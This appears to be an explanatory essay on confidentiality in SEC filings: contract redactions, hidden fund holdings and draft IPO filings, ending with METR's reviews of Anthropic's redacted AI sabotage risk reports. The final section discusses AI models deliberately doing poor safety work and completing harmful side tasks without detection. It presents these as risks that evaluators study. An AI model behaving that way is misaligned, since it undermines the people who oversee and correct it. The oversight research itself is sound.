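Since 2019, companies have been able to redact most contracts they file with the SEC without applying for permission, and they now redact more of them. Researchers have found that many redactions protect real trade secrets and that some hide bad news. A redaction therefore gives investors reason to be more suspicious, but not to assume the worst.

### How companies asked for permission

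The older procedure rests on two rules. Rule 406 covers documents that a company files when it offers shares to the public, and Rule 24b-2 covers the regular reports it files afterwards. The SEC's *Confidential Treatment Applications Submitted Pursuant to Rules 406 and 24b-2* (2019) sets out the steps, which are the same for both. The company publicly files the contract without the confidential terms and marks the gaps. At the same time, it sends the SEC a paper application containing:

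- a complete copy of the contract, with the confidential passages identified
- the exemption in the Freedom of Information Act that it relies on, usually the one for confidential business information, and why it applies
- a reason for the length of time it wants the terms kept secret
- a detailed explanation of why investors do not need the information.

SEC staff check whether any of the redacted terms are material and whether the company has removed more than it normally keeps private. If they have doubts, they telephone the company, which may have to restore some of the text. They then post an order granting the request alongside the company's other filings. An order typically lasts no more than ten years (Breheny, Fox and colleagues, 2023, *Guide to Maintaining Confidentiality of Commercially Sensitive Information*). While it is in force, nobody can get the redacted terms from the SEC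 under the Freedom of Information Act.

The SEC formally denied only one application from 2014 to 2018, according to agency figures in Wilhelm and Byrne's *Silent Treatment*. Companies withdrew 1% of applications after the staff decided that the information was too material to hide, and the staff granted 11% only after the company had reduced or changed its redactions. So about one application in eight needed correcting, even though every applicant knew that the SEC would have the full contract.

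### Redacting without asking first

The 2019 rules let companies redact information that was immaterial and would cause competitive harm if disclosed. In November 2020 the SEC dropped the competitive-harm test, following the Supreme Court's Argus Leader ruling on what counts as confidential. The information must now be immaterial, and the company must customarily and actually treat it as private or confidential. The company must state on the first page of the contract that whatever it removed meets both conditions.

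The second condition is easy to meet, because companies keep most of their contract terms private anyway. In practice, the main limit on redaction is materiality, which the company is the first to judge.

When the SEC changed the rules, it conceded that companies might now redact information that its staff would not have let them redact before. It thought the risk was small because it had rarely refused an application. That record is weaker evidence than it seems, because companies may have kept their requests modest when they had to justify them to someone who could read the missing text.

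The staff check redactions by asking the company in writing for a paper copy of the full contract with the redacted terms highlighted. If they are not satisfied, they ask the company to justify the redactions, and they can make it refile the contract with fewer of them. Breheny and colleagues explain that only the letter requesting the copy and the letter closing the review become public. Outsiders can therefore see that the staff checked a contract, but they can find out what concerned the staff only if the company refiles it and they compare the two versions. The staff review only some filings, so many redacted contracts are never checked this way.

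The change also makes it harder for outsiders to learn the redacted terms years later. Under the older procedure, the SEC held a full copy of the contract when an order expired, and anyone could then request it, though the company might still argue that the terms were confidential. Under the newer rules, the SEC usually keeps no full copy, and the redactions have no end date.

Contracts from before 2019 can also move to the newer rules. When an order that is more than three years old expires, the company may refile the contract in redacted form without sending the SEC the full text or an explanation, provided the redacted terms still meet the two conditions. The SEC expects many or most companies to choose this option. An analyst who has waited ten years to read a royalty rate may therefore find it still redacted.

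Anthropic's contracts are an example of redaction under the current rules. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes the 33 exhibits the company filed with its application to list its shares in October 2026. Investors can read that the chip company Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion in notes, normally at 9% annual interest, instead of cash for chip rent, and that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. But Anthropic redacted the revenue targets, the chip prices and the amounts of computing capacity that unlock Amazon's money.

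By citing the rule, Anthropic asserts that the revenue targets are not material. That could be true if, for example, the company expects to pass them easily. But $30 billion depends on the targets, and an investor who doesn't know them can't judge how likely Anthropic is to miss them.

Companies have redacted more since the change, even though the same reform reduced the number of contracts that most of them had to file. Wilhelm and Byrne estimated that companies filed 4,247 redacted exhibits in 2022, 61% more than the average of 2,635 a year between 2012 and 2018. For every 100 material contracts and merger agreements filed, there were about 11 redacted exhibits in 2018 and 19 in 2022. Wilhelm and Byrne found these exhibits by searching for standard phrases, which changed with the rules, so the comparison is approximate.

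Part of the increase probably came from companies, especially small ones, that had previously found applying too expensive. Others may have become bolder about redacting. If the SEC's staff would have corrected the same 12% as before, roughly 500 of the exhibits filed in 2022 contained redactions they would not have accepted in full.

The rules may change again, because SEC chairman Paul Atkins has ordered a comprehensive review of Regulation S-K, which contains them. In *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, he complains that the regulation makes companies disclose a lot of immaterial information.

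### How much a redaction should worry a reader

Suppose one contract in five contains bad news for investors. Suppose also that companies always redact bad news, and redact good news 30% of the time to keep it from rivals.

Of 100 contracts, 20 are bad, and companies redact all of them. Of the 80 good ones, they redact 24. That makes 44 redacted contracts, of which 20 are bad, so the chance that a redacted contract is bad is:

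0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 0.2 / 0.44 ≈ 45%

Given the redaction, the chance that the contract is bad rises from 20% to 45%, so it is still more likely to be good. A contract with no redactions is certain to be good in this model.

The result depends heavily on how often companies redact good news:

| Share of good contracts that companies redact | Chance that a redacted contract is bad |
|---|---|
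| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 71% |
| 30% | 45% |
| 60% | 29% |
| 100% | 20% |

A reader can roughly estimate that share by looking at what similar companies redact. A redacted unit price reveals very little if almost every company in the industry redacts its prices, but a company that redacts a contract's end date when hardly any others do should explain why.

Making redaction easier can also make each redaction a weaker sign of bad news. Suppose the number of redacted contracts in the model rose by 61%, from 44 to 71. Companies were already redacting every bad contract, so the additional ones would all be good, and the chance that a redacted contract was bad would fall to 28%. In reality, the SEC's staff used to prevent some improper redactions, so the new ones probably hide some bad news too.

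The assumption that companies always redact bad news is too strong, because some will follow the rules or fear a lawsuit. If companies redacted only 60% of bad news, the chance that a redaction hides bad news would be 33% instead of 45%. If every company followed the rules, no redaction would hide anything important to a reasonable investor. The model is therefore useful only if some companies break the rules or if investors care about things the law treats as immaterial.

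The first row of the table, where only bad news is redacted, matches a well-known result in economics. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers in 1981 that if disclosure costs nothing and nobody can lie, buyers should treat a seller's silence as bad news. Imagine three companies with contracts worth $100 million, $60 million and $20 million. Investors know these values but not which company has which contract. If all three stay silent, investors value each contract at the average, $60 million, so the company with the $100 million contract gains by publishing it. Investors then value each of the other two at $40 million, so the company with the $60 million contract publishes too, and investors can infer that the silent company has the $20 million contract.

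*Essays on Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 2001) reviews a large body of later theory, including Verrecchia's own work on costly disclosure. Suppose that publishing a contract costs a company $30 million because rivals learn from it. The company with the best contract still publishes, because it ends up with $70 million instead of $40 million. But the company with the $60 million contract would be left with only $30 million if it published, so it stays silent and is valued at $40 million. Investors can no longer tell it from the company with the worst contract. The 30% in the model represents companies like this one, which have decent news and a good reason to hide it.

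### What investors lose when companies redact

Anyone who trades shares risks dealing with someone who knows more. Dealers protect themselves by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices. Verrecchia and Weber (2006), in *Redacted Disclosure*, found that when companies redacted contracts, the part of the gap that covers this risk grew. They also found that fewer shares changed hands and that the market could absorb less trading without the price moving.

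Verrecchia and Weber also found that companies in competitive industries redacted more often, which fits the idea that they were protecting secrets from rivals. Loss-making companies also redacted more often, possibly to hide bad news. But young companies with valuable technology often lose money too, so this finding doesn't show whether loss-making companies were hiding bad news or protecting secrets.

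The cost of redaction is easier to measure in new listings. *Redacting Proprietary Information at the Initial Public Offering* (Boone, 2016) summarises a study by Boone, Ioannis Floros and Shane Johnson of 2,199 companies that went public between 1996 and 2011. About 40% of them redacted at least one important contract. Shares in a newly listed company usually rise on the first day of trading, which means the company could have sold them for more. The rise averaged about 21% in this sample, and it was about seven percentage points larger for companies that redacted than for those that didn't, after the researchers adjusted for other influences. On a $100 million offering, that difference is worth roughly $7 million to the first buyers, at the expense of the company and its earlier owners.

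Redacting companies also took 13 days longer to go public, and their share prices were more volatile for the next three years. They were younger and spent more on research than companies that didn't redact, which may explain some of these differences. The researchers adjusted for what they could measure, but investors may also find redacting companies hard to value for reasons that weren't measured.

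Even so, over the three years after listing, the redacting companies were more profitable than others in their industry, and their sales grew faster. Their insiders also sold shares more slowly, whereas insiders who knew of hidden bad news would have had a reason to sell quickly. An investor who assumed every redaction hid a problem would have misjudged many of these companies.

Barth, Landsman and colleagues found that a company can only partly make up for a redaction by telling investors more about other things. Forecasts and other statements about earnings did not reduce the uncertainty that came with redaction, probably because they were too general to replace the missing terms.

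### Whether companies hide bad news

Researchers can't read the missing terms, so they need another sign that managers knew something bad. In *Do firms redact information from material contracts to conceal bad news?*, Bao, Kim and Su (2022) used short selling, in which investors borrow shares and sell them in the hope of buying them back more cheaply. Short sellers and managers often know about the same problems. Bao and colleagues measured the short selling that factors unrelated to bad news didn't explain. To check that this remainder signalled trouble, they showed that it predicted falling share prices and later downward revisions to company accounts, and that insiders bought fewer shares, relative to their sales, when it was high.

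When the measure was high, companies made more requests to redact contracts in the following quarter, even after adjusting for competition. The link was stronger where managers had more to gain or less to fear from hiding bad news, for example where the chief executive's pay depended more on the share price, lawsuits were less likely, or large investors monitored the company less closely.

In their summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Bao and colleagues report that companies which redacted when short sellers were pessimistic later had worse profits and share returns. These companies also accounted for most of the increased risk of a sudden price crash associated with redaction. Companies that redacted when short sellers were not worried later did better. These results fit both the new listings and the model, and suggest that some companies were hiding trouble while others were protecting something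 valuable.

An obvious weakness of the study is that short sellers might be reacting to something that also leads companies to redact. A company entering a risky new business could attract short sellers and sign more sensitive contracts without hiding bad news. The later poor performance makes concealment more likely, but it can't show that the redacted terms contained the bad news.

In *Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?*, Thompson, Urcan and Yoon (2022) instead asked whether the missing terms mattered to investors. They pointed out that the SEC's original two conditions often conflict, because information valuable enough to help a rival will often interest an investor too. One contract they looked at before the study concerned an aloe vera gel product and specified the prices and quantities, according to SMU Cox's *Redacted* (2023), an article from Yoon's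 business school. Such terms could affect a forecast of the company's sales.

The researchers compared filings made between January 2007 and April 2019. Over the 253 trading days after a filing, share prices took longer to reflect new information if the company had redacted its contract. Insiders also bought and sold more shares immediately after a redacted filing. If the redacted terms were unimportant, people who knew them should have had no extra reason to trade.

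After the 2019 change, companies redacted 23% more often. This is well below the 61% that Wilhelm and Byrne found, but they counted exhibits differently and over different years. Insider trading after redacted filings became more pronounced, but the delay in share prices did not. This mixed evidence gives some support to the view that weaker oversight hurt investors. Profitable companies that spent heavily on research were the most likely to start redacting, which suggests that many of the new redactions protected good news.

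Bao, Gong and Su found that insiders who sold after a redacted filing made larger profits over the next six months, especially if the company had private bad news or the contract concerned research, licences or royalties. A seller profits by avoiding a later fall in the price. Insiders who bought seemed to do so to show confidence in the company rather than to exploit secret information.

Companies also redact for reasons that have little to do with rivals or bad news. Bao, Su and colleagues found more redaction among managers who feared a takeover (*Takeover Threats and Mandatory Disclosure Avoidance*). Yoo (2019) found that companies redact strategically when wage talks with a union are close (*Do Firms Leave Workers in the Dark Before Wage Negotiations?*). Such a company may well be hiding good news, since a union that learns of a profitable contract can ask for higher pay.

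### Learning the terms from the other party

Outsiders who question a redaction can often only suspect what it hides. In 2015 the financial news site TheStreet questioned redactions by SolarCity, a solar power company, and speculated that they hid something unfavourable. Asensio.com questioned heavy redactions in Universal Display's agreements with Samsung, which could have concealed weak sales of one of Universal Display's materials. The CLS Blue Sky Blog cites both as examples of doubts about redactions, not as proven concealment.

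Each party to a contract may have to describe it to investors, though. This helped analysts in 2026 learn about agreements under which Anthropic rents computing power from SpaceX. SpaceX had left these agreements out of its exhibits rather than redacting them, so the dispute was about whether it had to file them at all.

SpaceX disclosed the main terms of its computing deal with Anthropic when it prepared to list its shares. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 and that either side could end the deal with 90 days' notice. On 29 May, SEC staff asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the agreements themselves.

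A company must file a contract made in the ordinary course of business in several cases, including when its business depends substantially on the contract. SpaceX replied on 1 June that its business did not, arguing that it could easily find other customers for the computing power and could not depend on a contract that either side could leave on 90 days' notice. SpaceX's final prospectus, published on 12 June, added that neither side could give notice during the first three months (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic and SpaceX*, 2026).

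In October, Anthropic described the agreements in its own application to list its shares, and the terms had changed:

| | SpaceX's prospectus, June 2026 | Anthropic's filing, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Total value | About $44 billion to $46 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| When either side can first give notice | After three months | January and March 2027, under separate agreements |

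The analysts learned that the deal's monthly value had grown to about two and a half times its earlier level and that neither side could leave as early as before. SpaceX's filings between the prospectus and the end of October did not name Anthropic, but they showed that one unnamed customer's share of revenue had risen from 19.5% in the second quarter to 34.5% in the third. Bloomberg reported that this customer was Anthropic.

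This doesn't prove that SpaceX misled the SEC in June, because the companies amended their agreements afterward. But it gives analysts and SEC staff good reason to ask whether SpaceX could still say that its business did not depend on the deal. The staff's original question came during a review of SpaceX's listing that was, by several measures, more extensive than usual, according to the newsletter Deep Quarry. The staff might never have asked a less prominent company to explain.

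When both parties to a contract file it, investors can compare the two versions. Breheny and colleagues advise companies to agree with the other party on what to redact, so that one doesn't publish a term the other has hidden. If a hidden term does become public, the company may have to file the contract again with that term restored.

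## Investment holdings and draft share offerings kept secret for a limited time

Two kinds of secrecy at the SEC usually have an end date, unlike contract redactions, which no longer do. Large investment managers can ask to hide some of their shareholdings for up to a year at a time, and companies planning to sell shares can have SEC staff review their draft offering documents before the public sees them. After hidden holdings became public, researchers found that hedge funds' hidden shares had done better than the shares the same funds had disclosed, which supports the funds' claim that they had valuable ideas to protect. But by the time outsiders learned of a hidden holding, the fund had usually sold it.

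### How a fund hides a holding

In 1975 Congress decided that large investors should regularly tell the public which shares they own, which they do on Form 13F. According to the SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Form 13F* (2026), anyone who manages at least $100 million in US-traded shares and similar securities must file within 45 days of the end of each quarter. The form lists the shares a manager owns, but not short positions.

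A manager who wants to leave out a holding sends the SEC a separate confidential list and a written justification. The usual commercial reason is that the manager is still buying or selling the shares, and other investors could copy the trades or trade ahead of them. Another is that the manager has bought shares in a takeover target and is waiting for the deal to close. In a 1998 letter to managers, SEC staff warned that they would deny requests that gave only general reasons.

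Investment managers' requests to keep holdings secret must meet a stricter test than contract redactions. The information must fall under an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, and the SEC must also decide that secrecy serves the public interest and either protects investors or keeps markets orderly. The SEC revised its instructions for these requests in 2022 because of a Supreme Court decision (Federal Register, 2022). Managers still have to address the harm that disclosure would cause, which companies no longer have to do when they redact contracts.

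A manager can ask for three, six, nine or twelve months of secrecy, counted from the date the form was due, and can apply again for more time. When the SEC denies the request or the period ends, the manager has six business days to publish the holding in an amendment, which must state whether the request was denied or the period ended, and when. The form for holdings on 30 June 2026 was due on 14 August, so with a full year of secrecy the public would learn of a holding in late August 2027, almost 14 months after the reporting date.

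The secrecy can last indefinitely only if the form would reveal the holdings of a private individual, an estate or a personal trust.

Omitting a holding from a public form can mislead investors who don't know the list is incomplete. In August 1997 Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, left its well-known 8% stake in the bank Wells Fargo off its public form because it had reported the stake confidentially. Wells Fargo's share price fell 5.8% within an hour. The SEC tightened its rules the following year. Since January 2023 the form has also had a checkbox showing whether the manager has requested confidential treatment. Such a checkbox would have shown investors in 1997 that the list was incomplete, but not that Wells Fargo was the omitted holding.

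### How the hidden holdings performed

Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2013) conducted the largest study of these requests, *Uncovering Hedge Fund Skill from the Portfolio Holdings They Hide*. They matched the forms that managers filed electronically between March 1999 and June 2007 with the amendments that later revealed hidden holdings. This let them reconstruct what each manager had owned and which part of it the public could see at the time.

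Few managers asked for secrecy. After the researchers removed unusual filings, 232 of the 3,134 institutions in their sample had hidden holdings. Hedge funds, which are lightly regulated and often trade aggressively, made up about 30% of the institutions but 56% of the confidential filings. When a hedge fund hid holdings, those holdings averaged about a third of the value of its reported portfolio.

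If funds hide shares because they are still buying them, they should go on trading those shares for longer than the ones they disclose. They did:

| Average for hedge funds | Hidden holdings | Disclosed holdings |
|---|---|---|
| Later trading, as a share of all the company's shares | 0.96% | 0.34% |
| Largest position, compared with the first one reported | 6.55 times | 3.03 times |
| Time taken to reach the largest position | 2.58 quarters | 0.93 quarters |

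The hidden shares were also more likely to be in recent takeover targets (7.5% against 4.1%) and in smaller companies that fewer analysts followed. A fund that researches such a company is more likely to know something that other investors don't.

The researchers compared the returns on each fund's hidden holdings with those on its disclosed holdings over the same months. This largely prevents differences between good and bad funds from distorting the result. They adjusted the returns in two ways. One method removed the part explained by broad market patterns, and the other compared each stock with stocks of similar size, valuation and recent performance. Over twelve months, the hidden holdings outperformed the disclosed ones by 5.2 percentage points a year on the first method and 7.5 on the second.

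This advantage came mainly from shares that the funds were buying. In about a fifth of the hidden positions, the funds were selling. If they had known bad news about those companies, the shares should have done badly, but the researchers found no consistent pattern. Funds may have hidden these sales because a large seller gets a worse price when others know it is selling.

SEC denials provided another test because they forced funds to reveal holdings earlier than they wanted. When a denial led to disclosure within 180 days of the end of the quarter, the share price rose by an average of 0.5% over the three trading days around the disclosure and 1.2% over eleven, after adjusting for the market. Prices did not move significantly when funds whose requests had not been denied disclosed holdings after a similar delay. Investors may have reacted to what the fund knew or just copied a successful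 fund. Either explanation supports the funds' argument that early disclosure would have cost them money.

In *Why Do Hedge Funds Avoid Disclosure?*, Aragon, Hertzel and Shi (2013) studied a smaller sample of hedge funds' secrecy requests and also found that hidden positions earned significantly more than expected while they were secret. Managers were more likely to hide shares that are hard to trade in large amounts. Someone who buys ahead of the fund can push up the price of such shares the most.

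Together the studies give good evidence that most funds' stated reasons were true. They also give evidence against the suspicion that managers were hiding embarrassing losses, since Agarwal and colleagues found that the hidden shares had done slightly better than the disclosed ones over the previous year. But the hidden shares were more volatile, so some managers may have wanted their portfolios to look safer than they were. Funds could also have offset a hidden holding with short positions or private contracts that the form doesn't cover and the researchers couldn't see.

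Secrecy in general does not show that a fund is skilled, either. *Does Secrecy Signal Skill?* examines funds that keep information from their own investors. These funds did no better than open ones, and during the financial crisis they did worse than funds with similar strategies. The secretive funds were also more likely to ask the SEC to keep their holdings confidential.

Even when a fund had honest reasons for secrecy, investors who sold shares to it would probably have got a slightly better price if they had known who was buying and how much. But Agarwal and colleagues point out that funds would do less research if rivals could copy the results for free, and that this research helps make share prices more accurate. Their data show that the funds benefited from secrecy, but not whether the benefit to the market was larger than the loss to the sellers.

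### What happens when the SEC says no

The SEC denied 17.4% of the confidential filings in the study. It was much more likely to refuse a fund than a company that wanted to redact a contract. A fund's own record mattered most. A fund that had been denied half of its past requests was 27 percentage points more likely to have its next one denied than a similar fund with no denials.

Some funds kept requesting confidentiality anyway. D. E. Shaw, one of the largest hedge fund managers, filed a blank form on 14 August 2007, arguing that "copycat investors" were imitating its strategies. The SEC denied the request on 19 October. Ten days later, on the last day allowed, D. E. Shaw published 3,991 positions worth $79 billion. The SEC rejected every request the firm made during the study period.

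But the failed request still gave D. E. Shaw 11 extra weeks of secrecy, because a fund can leave holdings out while it waits for an answer. The SEC usually took two to twelve months to deny a request. Across the sample, denied requests kept holdings secret for about as long as other requests did. The SEC could remove much of this advantage by deciding faster.

Hidden stakes are also limited in size, because anyone who owns more than 5% of a company has to report it under separate rules that allow no confidential treatment. In the period studied, though, those rules sometimes set a later deadline than Form 13F.

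### Draft share offerings

A company that wants to sell shares to the public must file a registration statement describing its business, finances and risks. The company can first send the SEC a draft that the public does not see. SEC staff comment on the draft, and the company revises it.

The draft becomes public if the offering goes ahead. Linklaters' *SEC expands confidential submission options for registration statements* explains that a company making its first offering must publish the registration statement and earlier drafts at least 15 days before its road show, the series of meetings where it promotes the shares to investors. Without a road show, it must publish them at least 15 days before the date it wants the registration to take effect.

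According to the law firm Fried Frank (2025), Congress opened this route in 2012 to "emerging growth companies", a category for newer and smaller businesses, and SEC staff extended it to all first offerings in 2017. The extension is a staff policy, and the SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* reserves the staff's right to limit or end it.

In March 2025 the staff widened the policy again. Listed companies had been able to submit drafts confidentially only during their first year on the market. Breheny, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *SEC Expands Accommodations for Issuers Submitting Draft Registration Statements*, explain that companies can now do so no matter how long they have been listed. They need to give the public only two business days' notice before the offering. That is very little time to read a long document, although investors will already have the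 company's regular reports.

Two leading AI developers confidentially submitted draft share offerings in 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced its submission on 1 June, and OpenAI announced its own a week later. "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it," OpenAI said (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). The company added that it had not decided when to go public and that it might take a while. At that point, OpenAI had not publicly disclosed how much money it was making.

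SEC staff could read Anthropic's registration statement about four months before it became public in October. Investors can compare the drafts with the later versions to see what the company added, removed or reworded. For example, they can check whether the drafts mentioned the risk threshold that Anthropic told investors in November it had met.

The SEC waits at least 20 business days after a registration takes effect before it publishes its staff's comment letters and the company's replies, so people who buy shares in the offering have to decide without them. Buyers can guess what worried the staff from the changes between drafts, but they won't see a concern that the company answered without changing the text.

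These deadlines all depend on a road show or on the registration taking effect. If a company drops its offering before either happens, they don't require it to publish its drafts. This protects the company from revealing its finances to rivals without completing an offering. But outsiders may never learn about the drafts with the worst problems, if those problems stopped the offering.

### What outsiders can check once secrecy ends

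An expiry date lets outsiders find out whether past secrecy was justified. Researchers studying redacted contracts had only indirect signs of whether companies were hiding bad news, but Agarwal and colleagues could look up the hidden shares in the funds' amendments and calculate how they had performed. This would have revealed any losses the funds had been hiding.

Such a check may also discourage abuse, because a manager who claims to be halfway through buying a company's shares knows that anyone can later see whether the purchases continued. The check is incomplete, though, because the SEC doesn't publish its reasons for denying a particular request. Agarwal and colleagues had to infer the reasons statistically from the funds it had turned down.

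Later disclosure also helps only if someone looks for it. More than 90% of the hidden holdings in the study were missing from the commercial database that researchers normally used, even though the amendments disclosing them were on the SEC's website. An analyst who relied on the database would have seen only two of the 55 holdings that one fund manager, Stark Onshore Management, had hidden and later disclosed.

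The main weakness of letting secrecy expire is that the information may be too old to act on. Hedge funds had already sold 73% of their hidden holdings by the time they disclosed them. Prices barely moved when funds disclosed on their own schedule, which suggests that investors learned little they could still use. In November 2011, after two quarters of confidential treatment, Berkshire Hathaway revealed that it had invested $10.7 billion in IBM. People who had sold IBM shares in the meantime learned that Berkshire might have been the buyer, but they couldn't reverse the sale.

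## METR's reviews of Anthropic's redactions, October 2025 to May 2026

Since 2025 Anthropic has let METR, a nonprofit evaluator, read unredacted risk reports and comment publicly on the redactions. METR found the marked redactions in two reports reasonable. In May 2026 it reviewed part of a third report and found that the evidence in that part did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. Anthropic had left much of its evidence out of that report without marking it as redacted, and METR did not review whether the omissions were appropriate.

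### How METR came to read the full report

The first report METR reviewed was a pilot about sabotage risk, the chance that an AI model acting on its own contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. It covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and rated the risk very low but not negligible. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company's safety policy did not yet require such a report, and that Anthropic wanted to practise writing one and having it reviewed.

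On 20 August 2025, Anthropic gave a small team at METR the full draft and a version with its proposed redactions. The team could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel, but at first couldn't discuss the material with most of its METR colleagues. Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the argument and the redactions without revealing anything confidential. A team inside Anthropic wrote a parallel review, and METR read a draft of it.

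### Four criteria for a redaction

METR assessed the redactions on four criteria:

1. **Scope:** what kind of information the company removed, and how much.
2. **Justification:** whether METR agrees with the reasons the company gives publicly.
3. **Balance:** whether the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency.
4. **Materiality:** whether any redaction matters to METR's disagreements with the report's claims.

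The third criterion requires the weighing that American judges said they could not do in Seife's case. On a strict reading, the fourth would not count a redacted passage as material even if it were the main support for a claim that METR accepts. In practice, METR also considered whether redactions mattered to the claims it agreed with.

The redactions in the pilot report were fairly small. They covered how Anthropic trains its models, how it filters data, how its model generations differ, and how far its internal research had progressed. METR thought publishing these details would plausibly help competitors, and that the effect on transparency or safety would be marginal or negative.

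Anthropic (2025) marked the redactions with short notes in the text, some more useful than others. After a list of reasons why Opus 4 was unlikely to undermine safety research by deliberately doing poor work, a note reads, "One additional weak mitigating factor has been redacted." Anthropic had rated the four published reasons as one strong, one moderate and two weak, so a reader loses little by ignoring the missing one. A footnote about filtering training data reads only "Some additional detail here was redacted", so a reader cannot tell how much the detail matters.

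METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction where it occurred. Readers of the redacted version could not have checked this themselves, but anyone with both versions can do so just by comparing them.

### The missing evidence about differences between models

Part of Anthropic's argument depended on how much Opus 4 differed from its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7. People had used Sonnet 3.7 very widely, and Anthropic had seen no viable attempt at sabotage. That experience was a useful guide to how Opus 4 would behave if Opus 4 was only moderately more capable, but a much weaker one if the jump in capability was large.

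The redacted text included Anthropic's estimate of the jump in effective compute. Effective compute is the amount of computation a model's performance would have required if training algorithms had not improved. METR recommended that Anthropic summarise the redacted evidence, because it was especially important to METR's view of what Opus 4 could do. METR also wanted a summary of how Opus 4 differed from Opus 4.1, since Anthropic presented the report as covering both models.

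Anthropic then disclosed in the public version that it had given the reviewers a rough estimate of the increase in effective compute, along with some details comparing Opus 4 with Opus 4.1. It did not publish the estimate. METR considered this appropriate and said these were the only redactions material to its assessment.

Readers now knew what kind of evidence was missing and that an outside reviewer had seen it. Anthropic explained parts of its method, including how it had estimated the effect of better algorithms, but METR could not directly verify the most important redacted figure and had to take it partly on trust.

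Anthropic could have told readers more without giving the exact figure. It says elsewhere in the report that a gain equivalent to a fivefold increase in compute could make its conclusions inapplicable to a later model. If it had stated whether the jump from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 was above or below that threshold, readers could have judged how far the older model's record applied.

### The assurance checklist

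METR also needed information that was not in either version of the report. It sent Anthropic an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions that METR wanted to rely on. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and briefly explain its answer. The assumptions included the following:

- Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce an ability its safety policy tests for.
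- Anthropic knew of no unusual reason why the model's test results might be misleading.
- METR's access to the model was good enough to get results comparable to the best ones seen inside the company.
- Anthropic had shared everything it knew that researchers would consider essential for estimating the upper limit of the model's dangerous autonomous abilities.

The last of these helps with evidence that a company leaves out. If a developer omits an awkward result but confirms that it has shared everything essential, it has made a false statement rather than just stayed silent. METR published the checklist but could not publish the answers, so readers don't know which assumptions Anthropic confirmed.

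To check the answers, METR asked Anthropic to let employees read them and arranged private interviews with employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers, and METR could also approach others. By the time METR published its review, it had interviewed only one person. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one employee at a large company may not know about a problem in another team.

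METR's questions uncovered one mistake. Anthropic first said that its training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of the report and acknowledged "internal miscommunications" that had become clear only because of METR's questions. Nobody could have found this mistake by comparing the redacted and full versions, because Anthropic had not known about it.

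### Five redactions in the Opus 4.6 report

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote a similar report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* commits the company to asking every reviewer who sees the redacted text whether the redactions are appropriate. METR received a draft on 11 February, asked more than two dozen questions and sent back a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic revised its report by 3 March.

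METR therefore published two reviews. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the February draft, and an updated review with the same title covers the March draft. METR (2026) recommends the first because it assesses the report as Anthropic originally submitted it.

METR used the same four criteria. Anthropic had made five redactions and given a reason for each in a footnote. It labelled four "intellectual property protection", but METR found that one of these contained no intellectual property, although the text was commercially sensitive. Anthropic labelled the fifth "public safety reasons", and METR would have preferred "public safety and operational security reasons". These small corrections help readers who want to know whom a redaction protects.

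METR thought that publishing any of the five passages in full would disadvantage Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. It also thought Anthropic could publish some information from one passage with little disadvantage. The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions. METR wrote similarly in its own report on four AI companies that spring that, except where it noted otherwise, no further redacted information had been important to its conclusions.

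METR's correspondence with Anthropic influenced the Opus 4.6 reviews more than the redacted passages did. Some of Anthropic's private answers led METR to drop a criticism or treat it as less serious. METR marked these cases, so readers can see that its view depended on information they can't read. But METR did not review whether Anthropic should have included that information in its report.

Two details that METR did publish suggest why this matters. Anthropic had used an AI model to check whether its training tasks encouraged the model being trained to seek power, and its report said the check had failed to run on "a small minority" of tasks. METR gave the figure as 4% and added that Anthropic's staff had done a basic review of those tasks.

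The second detail concerned a test of whether the model could complete a harmful side task unnoticed. Anthropic told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made the model look slightly less dangerous, but it also made METR slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in Anthropic's other experiments. Anyone who read only Anthropic's report would have seen the result without this warning or a redaction mark to suggest that something was missing.

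### Evidence left out without a mark

METR next reviewed one section of Anthropic's broader risk report of February 2026, in which Anthropic rated the danger from AI that automates research as "very low". Opus 4.6 did too well on most of Anthropic's tests for those tests to rule the danger out, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported that none of the participants thought it could.

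Anthropic had privately sent METR the survey questions and summaries of its follow-up conversations. In METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), these reveal several weaknesses:

- The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% would both have chosen it.
- Five of the 16 employees first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR worried that employees might feel pressure to change their answers, although it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries.
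- One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic counted that person as a no.
- The survey asked what the model could do with "modest" improvements to the software around it. Anthropic's report left out the word "modest". Someone who doubted that modest improvements would be enough might have thought that larger ones would be.

METR expected Anthropic to correct the last two points. The missing word shows that even a small omission can make a result sound stronger.

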